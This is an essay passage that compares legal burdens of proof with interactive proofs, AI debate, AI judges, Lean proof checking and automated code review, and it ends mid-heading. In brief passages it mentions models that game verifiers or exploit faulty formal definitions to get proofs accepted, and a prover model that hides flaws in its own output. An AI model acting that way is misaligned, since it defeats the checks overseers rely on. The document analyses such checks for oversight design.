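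Kaplow would therefore set the standard by weighing the harm it deters against the useful activity it discourages. Courts should demand very strong evidence when people are hard to deter, the harm is small, and much useful activity is at risk. Weaker evidence should be enough when the harm is severe and easy to deter, and little useful activity is at risk. Neither choice of standard depends directly on whether the defendant is more likely than not to be liable.

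The mix of cases also affects what the civil standard means in practice. In Kaplow's examples, a court sees evidence of a particular strength and has to decide whether the act behind it was harmful or benign:

| Harmful acts in court | Benign acts in court | Harmful acts that produce this evidence | Benign acts that produce this evidence | Chance that the act was harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10% | 5% | 67% |
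| 20 | 100 | 10% | 5% | 29% |
| 200 | 25 | 2% | 8% | 67% |

The evidence in the first two rows is equally strong, but the court should find the defendant liable only in the first. In the third row, the evidence is more typical of a benign act, yet the defendant is probably liable because so few benign acts reach the court. A fact-finder who applies the civil standard as a probability needs to know how common each kind of case is, which they can rarely learn from a single trial.

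A stricter standard can even increase the number of false findings of liability. Suppose courts find 10 per cent of 100 innocent defendants liable, making 10 errors. A stricter standard lowers the rate to 6 per cent, but people now feel safe enough to do more of the harmless activity, and 200 innocent defendants reach court. Errors rise to 12. Kaplow does not claim that this effect usually dominates. A similar effect is possible in cases that begin with an investigation, such as murders, because weaker deterrence leads to more crimes, more investigations and more chances to accuse the wrong person.

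The economics paper *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) is more favourable to the civil standard. It finds that the standard can give people efficient incentives to take care, even if the evidence is imperfect and the parties may distort it. Kaplow argues that models produce very different results if they cover only whether people commit a harmful act or take precautions, and leave out the useful activity that people might give up. So it matters how much useful activity the fear of mistaken liability prevents. Kaplow acknowledges that the evidence needed to set standards in this way is not readily available.

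His approach is closest to the simple formula when the decision concerns future conduct, such as whether to approve a drug. The regulator compares the drug's likely benefits and harms, much as a doctor does when deciding whether to operate. A drug that helps fewer than half of patients may still deserve approval if the benefits are dramatic and the side effects mild.

### Whether a standard is a probability

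Many lawyers doubt that a standard of proof is a probability. One difficulty arises when a plaintiff has to prove several things. Suppose she must show that a driver was speeding and that her injury came from the crash, not from an earlier fall. If each is 70 per cent likely, she has proved each to the civil standard. But if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 49 per cent, so her claim as a whole is probably false. Legal scholars call this the conjunction paradox.

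Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, proposes that courts compare the probabilities of the two sides' accounts instead of asking whether the plaintiff's exceeds 50 per cent. In this example, her account has a probability of 49 per cent. The alternatives are that the driver was speeding but the injury was old (21 per cent), that the injury came from the crash but the driver was not speeding (21 per cent), and that neither point is true (9 per cent). Her account is more likely than any one of these, so she wins. This rule resolves the paradox, but a court that followed it in many such cases would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

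Ronald Allen and Alex Stein argue in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* that courts already decide cases by asking which explanation is more plausible, and that this works better than mathematical probability because it fits how people naturally reason. They also defend existing practice against Kaplow on the grounds that it fits well with the laws that guide people's conduct.

A court that compares explanations can err if all of them are poor. The trial judge made this mistake in the case of the *Popi M*, a ship whose owners blamed a submarine for its sinking.

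Kaplow argues for thresholds without requiring anyone to calculate a probability. If cases differ only in how likely the defendant is to have done the act, a consistent fact-finder who finds one defendant liable must also find liable every defendant who is more likely to have done it. Her decisions therefore follow some threshold, whether or not she can state it as a number.

### What judges and jurors do with the standards

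It is unclear whether real fact-finders apply the standards consistently. The choice of standard mattered in *Winship*, since the judge said the evidence met one standard but not the other. But Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's observation that nobody had found a way to measure the intensity of human belief.

In *Addington*, the US Supreme Court said it had found no study comparing how real or mock juries apply all three standards. It assumed only that people probably understand the difference between the lowest and highest standards better than the difference between either of them and the middle one. It still considered the choice of standard important, partly because it reflects how much society values individual liberty.

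Judges disagree about what probability the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, requires. Kaplow cites a 1982 survey of federal judges in which just over a third chose 75 per cent and nearly another third chose 70 or 80 per cent. The average was 74.99 per cent, which would correspond to treating a false finding as three times as bad as a missed true claim. The judges were asked only what the phrase meant to them, so their answers do not show how they would decide a case.

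In *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof* (1985), Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave mock jurors one of the three standards, either in the usual legal language or as a percentage, and compared their verdicts. With percentages, the plaintiff won less often as the standard rose, as intended. The legal wording did not have this effect. Mock jurors face none of the consequences of a real verdict, but the result suggests that changing the legal wording may have little effect on the balance between the two errors. Many commentators still resist putting a number on reasonable doubt.

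### Who should have to produce the evidence

The reasons for choosing a standard of proof do not determine which party should produce the evidence. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, argue that courts can use the burden of production to reduce the cost of resolving a dispute. In their model, both parties know what the evidence shows, and either would pay to present it if doing so would win the issue.

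Suppose a patient claims that a surgeon was negligent. If she has the burden, she presents the evidence only if it shows negligence, and the surgeon presents nothing because he would win anyway. If the surgeon has the burden, he presents the evidence only if it shows that he was careful, and she presents nothing. The court reaches the right answer either way, but the expected cost differs.

Suppose 10 per cent of surgeons in such cases are negligent, and presenting the evidence would cost the patient $1,500 and the surgeon $1,000. Putting the burden on the patient costs $150 on average, while putting it on the surgeon costs $900. The court should therefore put it on the patient, even though presenting the evidence would cost her more.

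Now suppose the surgeon left an instrument inside the patient, and that a negligent surgeon is 20 times as likely as a careful one to do this. The probability of negligence rises to about 69 per cent. Placing the burden on the patient would now cost about $1,030, and placing it on the surgeon would cost about $310, so it should pass to him. The two costs would be equal if a negligent surgeon were six times as likely to do this.

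Courts do shift the burden in cases like this, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Hay and Spier explain several other rules in the same way. Someone who says he has repaid a debt must prove it, because producing a receipt is easier than proving that no payment was made. American taxpayers usually have the burden in income tax disputes because they have better access to their own financial records.

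In this model, the burden of production is independent of the standard of proof. Suppose the surgeon has the burden and, if he had been careful, could easily have shown an undisputed video of the operation. If he stays silent, the court can infer that he was negligent, even if it requires 99 per cent certainty. But if the video is lost, or he never knew what it showed, his silence is much weaker evidence of negligence. He may then lose even though he was careful, so the burden affects who suffers from errors as well as what the case costs.

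Sobel (1985), in *Disclosure of evidence and resolution of disputes*, considers two parties who each know the strength of their own claim. Each can prove it at a cost or stay silent, but neither can misrepresent it. The judge rules for the party whose claim seems stronger, taking silence into account. The model typically has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, either party has some chance of winning without presenting proof. In the other, one party wins only by proving its claim. A rule on the burden of proof determines which equilibrium occurs, but Sobel finds no rule that is always better for society.

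Giving the burden to the party with the best access to evidence also has disadvantages. If defendants have the burden, a plaintiff with a false claim can sue, hoping the defendant will settle to avoid the cost of disproving it. Hay developed a separate model that includes the decision to sue, settlement and parties who are unsure whether a claim is justified. Sanchirico's *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (2008) often reaches the opposite conclusion from Hay and Spier. Sanchirico argues that if the dispute is about how one party behaved, people in that party's position have the strongest incentive to behave well when the other side has the burden. By this argument, the patient should have the burden even though the surgeon may have the best evidence about the operation.

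### When the listener can check only one thing

A party may be able to present only the most favourable part of its evidence, but these models assume that it presents all of it, or at least cannot distort the strength of its claim. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. The speaker knows two facts that determine whether the request is justified, but the listener can check only one of them.

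Suppose each fact has a score that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the request is justified if the two scores add up to at least 1. Half of all requests are then justified. If the listener always checks the first score and accepts if it is at least 0.5, she accepts a quarter of the unjustified requests and rejects a quarter of the justified ones.

She can do better by letting the speaker choose which score she checks, since a speaker with a good case can then point to its strongest part. But a speaker with a bad case will do the same, so she has to raise the threshold:

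| Who chooses the score | Score needed | Unjustified requests accepted | Justified requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| Speaker | 0.50 | 50% | 0% |
| Speaker | 0.67 | 22% | 11% |
| Speaker | 0.92 | 1.4% | 69% |

A threshold of two-thirds gives the fewest total errors of any rule that checks one score. The listener does not have to commit to it in advance, because she would choose the same threshold after seeing the score. If the speaker always shows the higher score and that score is exactly two-thirds, the other is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to two-thirds, so there is an even chance that it is at least the one-third needed. The request is more likely than not to be justified if the score shown is higher than two-thirds, and more likely to be unjustified if it is lower.

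The last row gives the best threshold of this kind if accepting an unjustified request is ten times as bad as rejecting a justified one. At that threshold, the listener accepts hardly any unjustified requests but rejects more than two-thirds of the justified ones. If she could check both scores, she would make no errors, so the weighting would not matter.

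## Where the comparison with legal burdens holds and where it fails

Someone writing rules for an AI judge (a model that decides claims made by people or other models) could borrow from the courts, which have long experience with claims that remain in doubt. But a borrowed rule works only if the feature it depends on exists in both settings. Burdens of proof and interactive proofs are most alike in how unproven claims are handled. They differ more in what their error limits describe and in whether they guarantee that a true claim can succeed.

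### Earlier comparisons

Computer scientists have mostly compared interactive proofs with questioning in court. *CSI 5138* (2023), a set of University of Ottawa lecture notes, likens an interactive proof to a cross-examination. Its prover is a criminal suspect who wants to prove his innocence. In criminal law, however, the prosecution must prove guilt, and a suspect who says nothing can still be acquitted.

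Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between two models in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They call human debates a useful analogy, especially legal arguments in which experts explain details to judges or juries who lack their knowledge. But lawyers must argue for their own side, whereas the models may choose their positions and may even agree. The following year, a team at OpenAI added a mechanism called cross-examination, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup*.

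*Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares debate with the rules on what a jury may hear. US courts generally admit relevant evidence, but a judge may exclude it if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The post suggests training debaters to avoid arguments that carry a similar danger, or having a mediator remove them before the debate's judge sees them.

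*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to the subject of burdens. It describes the burden of proof as a mechanism for managing uncertainty, which an AI system deciding civil cases would have to apply. None of these works compares burdens of proof with soundness and completeness feature by feature, so most of that comparison has to rest on inference from the definitions:

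| Feature | One prover | Debate | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody proves the claim | It fails | Depends on the protocol | The party with the burden loses |
| Who must produce something | The prover | Each debater, at different stages | Each party, on its own issues |
| What the error limit or standard describes | How often a false claim passes | How often the wrong side wins | How likely this claim is to be true |
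| Whom the rules protect | The verifier | The verifier and the debater who is right | The litigants |
| Whether a true claim can succeed | Yes, with the right prover | Yes, with an honest and able debater | Only if the evidence exists |
| Repetition | New random questions | New random choices or samples | Rare, and mostly on the same evidence |

### When nobody proves the claim

When the evidence does not settle a question, a court rules against the party with the burden of proof, just as a verifier rejects a silent prover. To apply this rule, an AI judge must first recognize that the evidence is inconclusive. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* warns that a system that decided the question anyway would undermine procedural justice.

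Current models often pick a side even when the evidence conflicts. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested fact-checking models that could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, a panel of three judges chose "supported" or "refuted" 18.7 per cent of the time. Four other models, judging alone, did so between 21.3 and 48.0 per cent of the time. Their instructions included a detailed description of the "conflicting" verdict, three examples and a direction not to pick a side in such cases.

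One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but qualified it for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. Models picked a side about as often when the evidence was insufficient. When Xu separately asked two of the models whether the evidence was two-sided, they answered yes in about two-thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

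Telling a model about the default is therefore not enough, and an ordinary program can enforce it more reliably. In the system described in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a model rates each passage of evidence and then gives a verdict. The program accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the model rated at least one passage as favoring that verdict with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise it changes the verdict to "not enough information". This resembles the burden of production, with the program in the role of a trial judge who keeps an issue from the jury when there is too little evidence.

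Someone still has to decide what to do when the verdict is "not enough information". In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), models set each other questions and criticize the answers. If the model judges disagree about a criticism, people review it, and if they cannot resolve it, the exchange does not count towards the results. The adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) may likewise rule that an exchange is "unresolved". A benchmark loses little by discarding an exchange, but an overseer has to do something with a program waiting for release, so the rules must specify what happens to the program in that case.

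The default can also depend on the order in which a program applies its rules. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 that checks whether evidence supports a claim. One copy acts as a sceptic with a veto. But the program counts votes before it applies the veto, so the sceptic cannot block a claim that the other two accept. Reversing the order would make rejection the default whenever the sceptic objected.

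### Duties that pass between debaters

Sedoc and colleagues write that a single prover has the burden of generating the whole proof, while the verifier checks individual steps. Debate divides this work. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice must write out her argument, and Bob must then name a step that he says is wrong. Similarly, the accused in the self-defence case must produce some evidence once the prosecution has produced its own. In both settings, a new issue gives the other side its own duty.

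Some debate rules treat unanswered arguments more strictly than trials do. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) gives its judges the rule that debaters must address every major opposing argument, and that any they drop count as conceded. In a trial, a party that ignores damaging evidence will probably lose the point, but the fact-finder may still disbelieve the evidence. The debate rule makes the loss of the point automatic, which saves the judge time but could let a dishonest debater win by making more arguments than its opponent has room to answer.

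*AI safety via debate* takes the opposite approach, letting a debater win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. An honest debater then needs to win only one point, but may also lose the debate over a single mistake. Michael and colleagues did not require their judges to vote against anyone caught in a lie, partly because honest human debaters sometimes misread the story. An AI judge that uses the one-flaw rule should therefore let debaters correct small errors before it decides.

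These duties are fair only if both sides have the means to meet them. Michael and colleagues review criticisms of adversarial trials, including that results depend on the advocates' skill. In US criminal cases, the prosecution usually has more money, help from the police and forensic laboratories, and better access to the crime scene. Trials can also be so expensive that defendants accept plea bargains against their own interests. In AI debates, using the same model on both sides could reduce differences in skill and information, though two copies of one model may still miss the same flaw. AI debates also cost much less to run at length than trials do.

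Equal ability also affects what a judge can infer when a debater fails to refute an argument. Michael and colleagues suggest that, at worst, judges can decide a debate only when one side has positively proved its case. As debaters improve, judges may be able to treat such a failure as proof of the argument. The rules for an AI judge should therefore require positive proof until tests show that the opposing model reliably finds flaws of the relevant kind.

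### Error rates and probabilities

The soundness error limits how often false claims pass, whereas a standard of proof concerns how likely a particular claim is to be true. Suppose a verifier receives 100 true claims and 900 false ones. It accepts 95 per cent of the true claims and, in the worst case, 5 per cent of the false ones. In that case it accepts 95 true claims and 45 false ones, so 32 per cent of the claims it accepts are false.

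An accepted claim is then 68 per cent likely to be true. This would meet the civil standard, but not the 75 per cent that federal judges, on average, associated with clear and convincing evidence. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2026) puts the criminal standard at 90 to 99 per cent.

If the verifier repeats the exchange with independent questions and accepts only claims that pass every round, the figures change quickly:

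| Rounds | True claims accepted, out of 100 | False claims accepted, out of 900 | Accepted claims that are true | The same share if only 10 of the 1,000 claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 45 | 68% | 16% |
| 2 | 90 | 2.3 | 97.6% | 78% |
| 3 | 86 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 98.6% |

Two rounds cut the share of wrong acceptances to about 2.4 per cent, but also lead the verifier to reject about five more true claims. The last column shows that the same verifier gives much weaker assurance when true claims are rare.

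Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives a formula that connects the two kinds of figure. The likelihood ratio, LR, is the acceptance rate for true claims divided by the acceptance rate for false ones. If a share π of all claims are true, then a share α of the accepted claims will be true only if:

LR ≥ α / (1 − α) × (1 − π) / π

One round in the example has a likelihood ratio of 19. If one claim in ten is true, the verifier needs a ratio of 9 for its acceptances to be right half the time, 81 for them to be right 90 per cent of the time, and 891 for 99 per cent. Two rounds raise the ratio to 361, and three raise it to 6,859.

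Pollanen applies the formula to the tools that US courts use to predict whether defendants released before trial will commit violence. These tools assess more than a million people a year. If 3 per cent of defendants will be rearrested for violence, a "high-risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of about 2 to 6, so only about 6 to 16 per cent of such labels would be right. Rescaling the scores would not help, because the tool would still rank the defendants in the same order. An AI judge that only restates its confidence has the same problem.

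A defender of the comparison can reply that the formula makes the two ideas interchangeable. An overseer who wants 95 per cent of accepted claims to be true can use it to calculate the highest soundness error allowed. If the verifier accepts 95 per cent of true claims, the soundness error can be at most about 0.56 per cent when one claim in ten is true, and about 0.05 per cent when one in a hundred is.

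This reply works if the overseer knows the share of true claims. But that share can change, especially if a lenient judge encourages provers to submit more false claims. The soundness guarantee would still hold, but a probability based on last month's claims would be out of date. The overseer should therefore audit a random sample of all submitted claims, including rejected ones, and regularly update the estimated share of true claims.

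Lawyers also disagree about whether a high probability is enough. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* discusses this as the "proof paradox". If 600 of 1,000 spectators enter a stadium without paying and the organizers sue one spectator at random, the defendant is 60 per cent likely to owe the money. Many people still think he should win because none of the evidence is about him in particular. A verifier questions the prover about the particular claim, so its verdict rests on more than group statistics. But the 68 per cent still depends partly on other people's claims, so a court might hesitate to use it.

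### Whose risk the rules limit

In court, a stricter standard of proof protects one litigant by increasing the other's risk of suffering an error. Soundness instead protects the verifier from relying on a false claim. Completeness gives an honest prover some protection, but only if it can follow the right strategy.

The abstract of a talk at Aarhus University describes legal doctrine as "balancing the harms" because courts assume that they cannot honour everyone's rights, and it presents zero-knowledge proofs as a way to honour all of them. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In the ball game, for example, the prover tells the verifier only whether he swapped the balls, which he already knows.

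So a proof system can protect both the verifier and the prover's secrets, but protecting her secrets does not protect her from wrongful rejection. Debate does more to answer the objection because it is defined to protect whichever debater is right, so it resembles a court more closely than a single-prover system does.

With an AI judge, however, the people harmed by an error may be neither the prover nor the verifier. If the judge wrongly accepts that a medical program is safe, patients suffer, while the two debating models lose at most some reward. The designer has to identify the people who could be harmed and set the error limits with them in mind.

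*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) shows how a designer can build in protection for one party. Its system predicts whether a defendant is guilty, and includes a model that generates arguments for the defence to counter a bias towards guilty verdicts. The process ends early if it finds clear innocence, but not if it finds clear guilt. The system was designed for civil-law countries, where courts rely less on earlier cases, though the paper argues that the defence model would also be useful elsewhere.

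### True claims that nobody can prove

Completeness guarantees that a suitable prover can get a true claim accepted. Courts cannot guarantee this, because someone who lent a friend cash without a receipt or witness may have a true claim and no way to prove it.

Goldreich explains that proof systems deal with self-contained claims, which include all the information needed to check them. For example, whether a set of equations has a whole-number solution depends only on the equations. The claim that the loan took place is not self-contained, because it depends on an event that left no trace. An AI judge will receive both kinds of claim. It may have to decide whether a program can ever divide by zero, which depends on the program's code, or whether a user agreed to a change, which depends on what the user said.

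Completeness doesn't guarantee that anyone can build the right prover, so the contrast with legal burdens is weaker than it looks. Goldreich's 1994 survey discusses how powerful the prover has to be. A prover with limited computing power is sometimes enough if it has extra information, such as a record of the computation that produced the result. People similarly keep contracts and receipts so they can prove their claims later.

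This suggests that the developer should have models record their tool calls, test results and instructions as they work, so that an AI judge can expect a model to prove what those records would show. If nobody kept a record, a model's failure to prove a claim is only weak evidence that the claim is false.

Sometimes the evidence exists but its owner does not want to reveal it. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) discusses companies that must either expose a trade secret in court or fail to support their claim. It proposes that they use zero-knowledge proofs to show whether their secrets are similar without disclosing them. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs, co-wrote the article.

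The same idea could help criminal defendants. *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) presents a prototype for cases where the police want to keep their investigative software secret. It lets a defence expert challenge the software and verify the police's claims without the software being revealed. These methods remove one reason why true claims fail, but they cannot replace lost evidence or show that a witness told the truth.

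Courts can also relax the burden. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* mentions exceptions for weaker parties, such as consumers, and for negative facts, which are hard to prove. Before imposing a burden on a model, an overseer can test whether it is realistic by having an honest prover argue to the judge for claims already known to be true. If the judge rejects nearly all of them, the burden effectively bars even true claims.

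### Asking again

Repetition made the verifier in the example much more reliable because each round used new random questions. A trial, however, is usually final, and even if a court orders a retrial, the new jury will probably hear much the same witnesses and see the same documents.

Repetition helps much less when every round relies on the same evidence. Suppose that 36 of the 900 false claims rest on forged documents that the verifier always accepts, while each of the others has a 1 per cent chance of passing. After one round, about 45 false claims pass, as before. After two, the 36 forgeries still pass, and about 29 per cent of acceptances are wrong instead of 2.4 per cent. A third round raises the figure to about 30 per cent, because it rejects more true claims but none of the forgeries.

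The law has some forms of repetition. A laboratory can repeat a DNA test on a new sample. Twelve jurors may catch mistakes that one would miss, but they all hear the same evidence. An appeal court can review the result, but it usually relies on the trial record.

A panel of AI judges has a similar limitation because, as Xu notes, majority voting reinforces a bias the judges share instead of averaging it out. Disagreement among the judges does not prove that a panel is reliable either. The AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* was unanimous in only 38.3 per cent of its decisions, and the paper's main findings do not rely on the jury. Under a rule requiring unanimity, the other 61.7 per cent of decisions would have ended in the default outcome.

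If the checks are independent, repetition can help even a poor judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proves that a protocol with an imperfect checker still qualifies as an interactive proof if its minimum rate of accepting true claims is sufficiently far above its maximum rate of accepting false ones. The conference organizer who checked correctly 80 per cent of the time accepted at least 23 per cent of true claims and at most 4.7 per cent of false ones. If she repeated the whole procedure 100 times and accepted a claim that passed at least 12 times, both error rates would be below 0.3 per cent. This would take up to 600 checks. The theorem treats the checker as a program, and applying it to a real person would require further work.

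Interactive proofs and trials also treat surprise differently. The prover in the ball game must not know whether the verifier will swap the balls. In criticisms of adversarial trials, Michael and colleagues include "trial by ambush", where advocates can gain an advantage by keeping evidence secret. An AI judge can give both sides the same evidence in advance and still choose its questions at random.

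Trials have finality, an advantage that interactive proofs lack unless the designer adds it. If a prover can resubmit rejected claims, and each attempt is independent with a soundness error of 5 per cent, a false claim has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 tries. The rules should therefore limit resubmissions or require new evidence for each one. Repeated checks should count as independent only if the judge draws new questions and does not rely on the same doubtful evidence each time.

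### Choosing what someone has to prove

An AI judge can require proof that an output is safe or proof that it is flawed. Interactive proofs exist for both kinds of claim if the claim can be written as a formula, but the theory does not determine which proof an overseer should require.

The choice would make little difference if the prover could always prove the truth. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and that the judge accepts 95 per cent of sound proofs and 5 per cent of false ones. Under either rule, the judge releases 5 flawed outputs and holds back 45 safe ones.

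Now suppose that the prover can construct a proof of the truth in only 60 per cent of cases. The judge accepts 95 per cent of these proofs, so the prover succeeds in 57 per cent of cases. The two rules then give very different results:

| Rule | Flawed outputs released | Safe outputs held back |
|---|---|---|
| Release an output only if someone proves it safe | 5 | 387 |
| Release an output unless someone proves it flawed | 43 | 45 |

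The first rule releases 38 fewer flawed outputs but holds back 342 more safe ones, so it is better if releasing a flawed output is more than nine times as harmful as holding back a safe one. Flaws are often easier to prove, because a critic may only need to point to one. If the prover can prove the flaw in 90 per cent of the flawed outputs, the second rule releases only 14.5 of them on average. The first rule is then better only if a flawed release is more than 36 times as harmful.

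These figures also depend on the prover trying to prove the truth. A model that tries to get its own output released can succeed under the second rule by not disclosing a flaw. The first rule still limits false acceptance if its soundness guarantee holds, so it is safer when the model that wrote the output is also the only prover.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar choice in the libel case *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986). Pennsylvania law required a newspaper to prove that its statements about a businessman were true. The Court held that, on matters of public concern, the plaintiff must prove the statements false. It accepted the risk of leaving some false speech unpunished to reduce the risk of discouraging true speech. *Statistical Error and Legal Error* (1988) points out that both errors remain possible whoever has the burden. A newspaper might convince a court that a false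 statement is true, and a plaintiff might win even though the newspaper told the truth.

The law usually requires claimants to prove their own claims and presumes criminal defendants innocent, but these rules reflect judgements about fairness and harm that do not follow from the definition of a burden of proof. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) similarly considers legal standards a policy matter outside probability theory. The theory can describe what a standard will do but cannot explain why a society chose it. The cost formula has the same limitation, because somebody must first decide how harmful each error is.

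In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues require the developer to prove safety. A developer could also invite proofs that an output is safe or that it is flawed, releasing outputs shown to be safe and blocking those shown to be flawed. If the prover succeeds in 57 per cent of cases, roughly 400 of the 1,000 outputs would remain undecided. The developer could keep those blocked until human reviewers decide.

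## Verification in use: proof assistants, code review and safety claims

Mathematicians who use a proof assistant follow a strict version of this rule, since they accept nothing until somebody has proved it. Automated code review usually follows the opposite rule, because a change meets no objection unless the reviewer finds a fault. When AI developers claim their models are safe, it is often unclear what follows if the claim remains unproved.

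### Proofs that a computer checks

Proof assistants such as Lean check formal proofs with a small piece of code called the kernel, which confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. It applies the same rules whether a proof was written by a professor or by a language model trained to get proofs accepted. Unless the kernel has a bug, its soundness error is zero. An overseer who requires zero soundness error can check only claims with written proofs, but this restriction matters less in mathematics, where people already write proofs.

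The strict checking that makes proof assistants sound also causes false rejections. Published proofs routinely skip steps, and the kernel rejects even a correct proof until somebody fills the gaps. It also can't accept a true statement until somebody has proved it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that in any consistent system of this kind, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof.

Filling the gaps in a very long proof takes enormous labour. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of finite symmetries, which are like the primes for whole numbers. According to Scientific American, its proof runs to some 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In a 2024 discussion among Lean users, preserved in leanprover-community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one participant thought it hopeless to ask humans to formalize the proof and proposed it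 as a standard challenge for AI.

Human checkers can be too lenient with a very long proof. Mathematicians declared the classification of finite simple groups complete in the 1980s, although the part about quasithin groups was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap in 2004. A proof assistant's kernel would not have accepted the theorem until then. We cannot infer from one exceptionally long proof how common such gaps are elsewhere. If AI models can write out the steps that published proofs skip, they will reduce false rejections without weakening soundness, because the kernel still checks every step.

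### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its authors intended. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification theorem in Lean without its proof. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on a list of kinds of group that includes 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Van Doorn defined most of these by listing generators and the equations they satisfy.

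A mistake in a definition can make the list of simple groups too narrow or too broad. If the list leaves out a real group, the statement is false and nobody can prove it, so failed attempts should eventually expose the mistake. If one kind of group on the list accidentally includes every group, or the definition of "simple" is so strict that no group meets it, the statement becomes trivial and the kernel accepts a one-line proof. The mistakes most likely to go unnoticed are therefore those that make the theorem easier to prove, and a model rewarded for accepted proofs could learn to exploit them.

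Van Doorn's version also uses an axiom that lets Lean accept any statement without proof. This did no harm in a project that set out only to state theorems, but with the same axiom Lean would accept that 1 equals 2. Anyone relying on a formal proof should therefore check its axioms, which Lean can list automatically, and its definitions, which a person has to read. They can test a definition by proving familiar facts from it, such as that the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements. The participant in the Lean discussion expected the sporadic groups to be easy to define but much harder to prove anything about, so such tests take work. Checking the definitions is still far less work than checking 15,000 pages.

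### A reviewer that withholds its doubts

When an automated code reviewer reports a bug in a change, the developer has to verify that the bug is real. The reviewer's precision is the share of its comments that are right, and its recall is the share of real bugs that it reports. In 2024 OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model that criticizes code, and a way to adjust how aggressively it looks for problems. A more aggressive search finds more bugs but also reports more that don't exist.

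Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained for its coding system, Codex. They gave up some recall for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Developers get fewer false alarms, but the people who use the program suffer the effects of any bug the reviewer doesn't report.

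They want each comment's expected benefit to exceed its expected cost. Let p be the probability that the comment is right, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the damage done by a false alarm. The comment is worth making if pS is greater than V + (1 − p)F, which means:

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

If checking is free, V is zero and this is the same as the threshold for courts, with S as the loss from missing a true claim. Suppose that checking takes 5 minutes and that a false alarm does damage worth another 10:

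| Saved if the comment is right | Probability needed | If checking were free |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Never worth making | 83% |
| 20 minutes | 50% | 33% |
| 1 hour | 21% | 14% |
| 50 hours | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The first row shows why Trębacz and colleagues would rather a reviewer not report a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook, even if the reviewer is certainly right. The last row shows why even a faint suspicion of a very serious bug is worth reporting. A single preference for precision therefore suits some bugs better than others, and the team lets developers adjust the balance with their own instructions.

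Trębacz and colleagues reverse the priorities in training, where automated checks on a model's code aim to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they sometimes flag correct code. This fits the experiments in which models learned to produce wrong answers that their verifier accepted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one verifier for both purposes risks failing at both.

It is harder to tell how well the reviewer works in use. Developers change their code after 52.7 per cent of its comments, but this measures precision only roughly, because a developer may ignore a correct comment or follow a mistaken one, and it does not measure recall. On changes written entirely by Codex, developers acted on 46 per cent of the comments, compared with 53 per cent on changes written by people. Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may miss the same bugs. Trębacz and colleagues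 consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code so far, but they measured recall only on bugs people had already found, so a bug that everyone overlooked would not affect the result.

A code review bot can score perfectly on some measures without making any suggestions. *The Verification Stack* (2026), from OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, defines precision as the share of the company's review bot's suggestions that developers adopted, and counts a change with no suggestions as perfectly precise. A bot that never commented would have zero recall, defined as the share of adopted suggestions that came from the bot, but recall also omits any bug that neither the bot nor a human reviewer noticed.

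### Reports that cost more to check than to make

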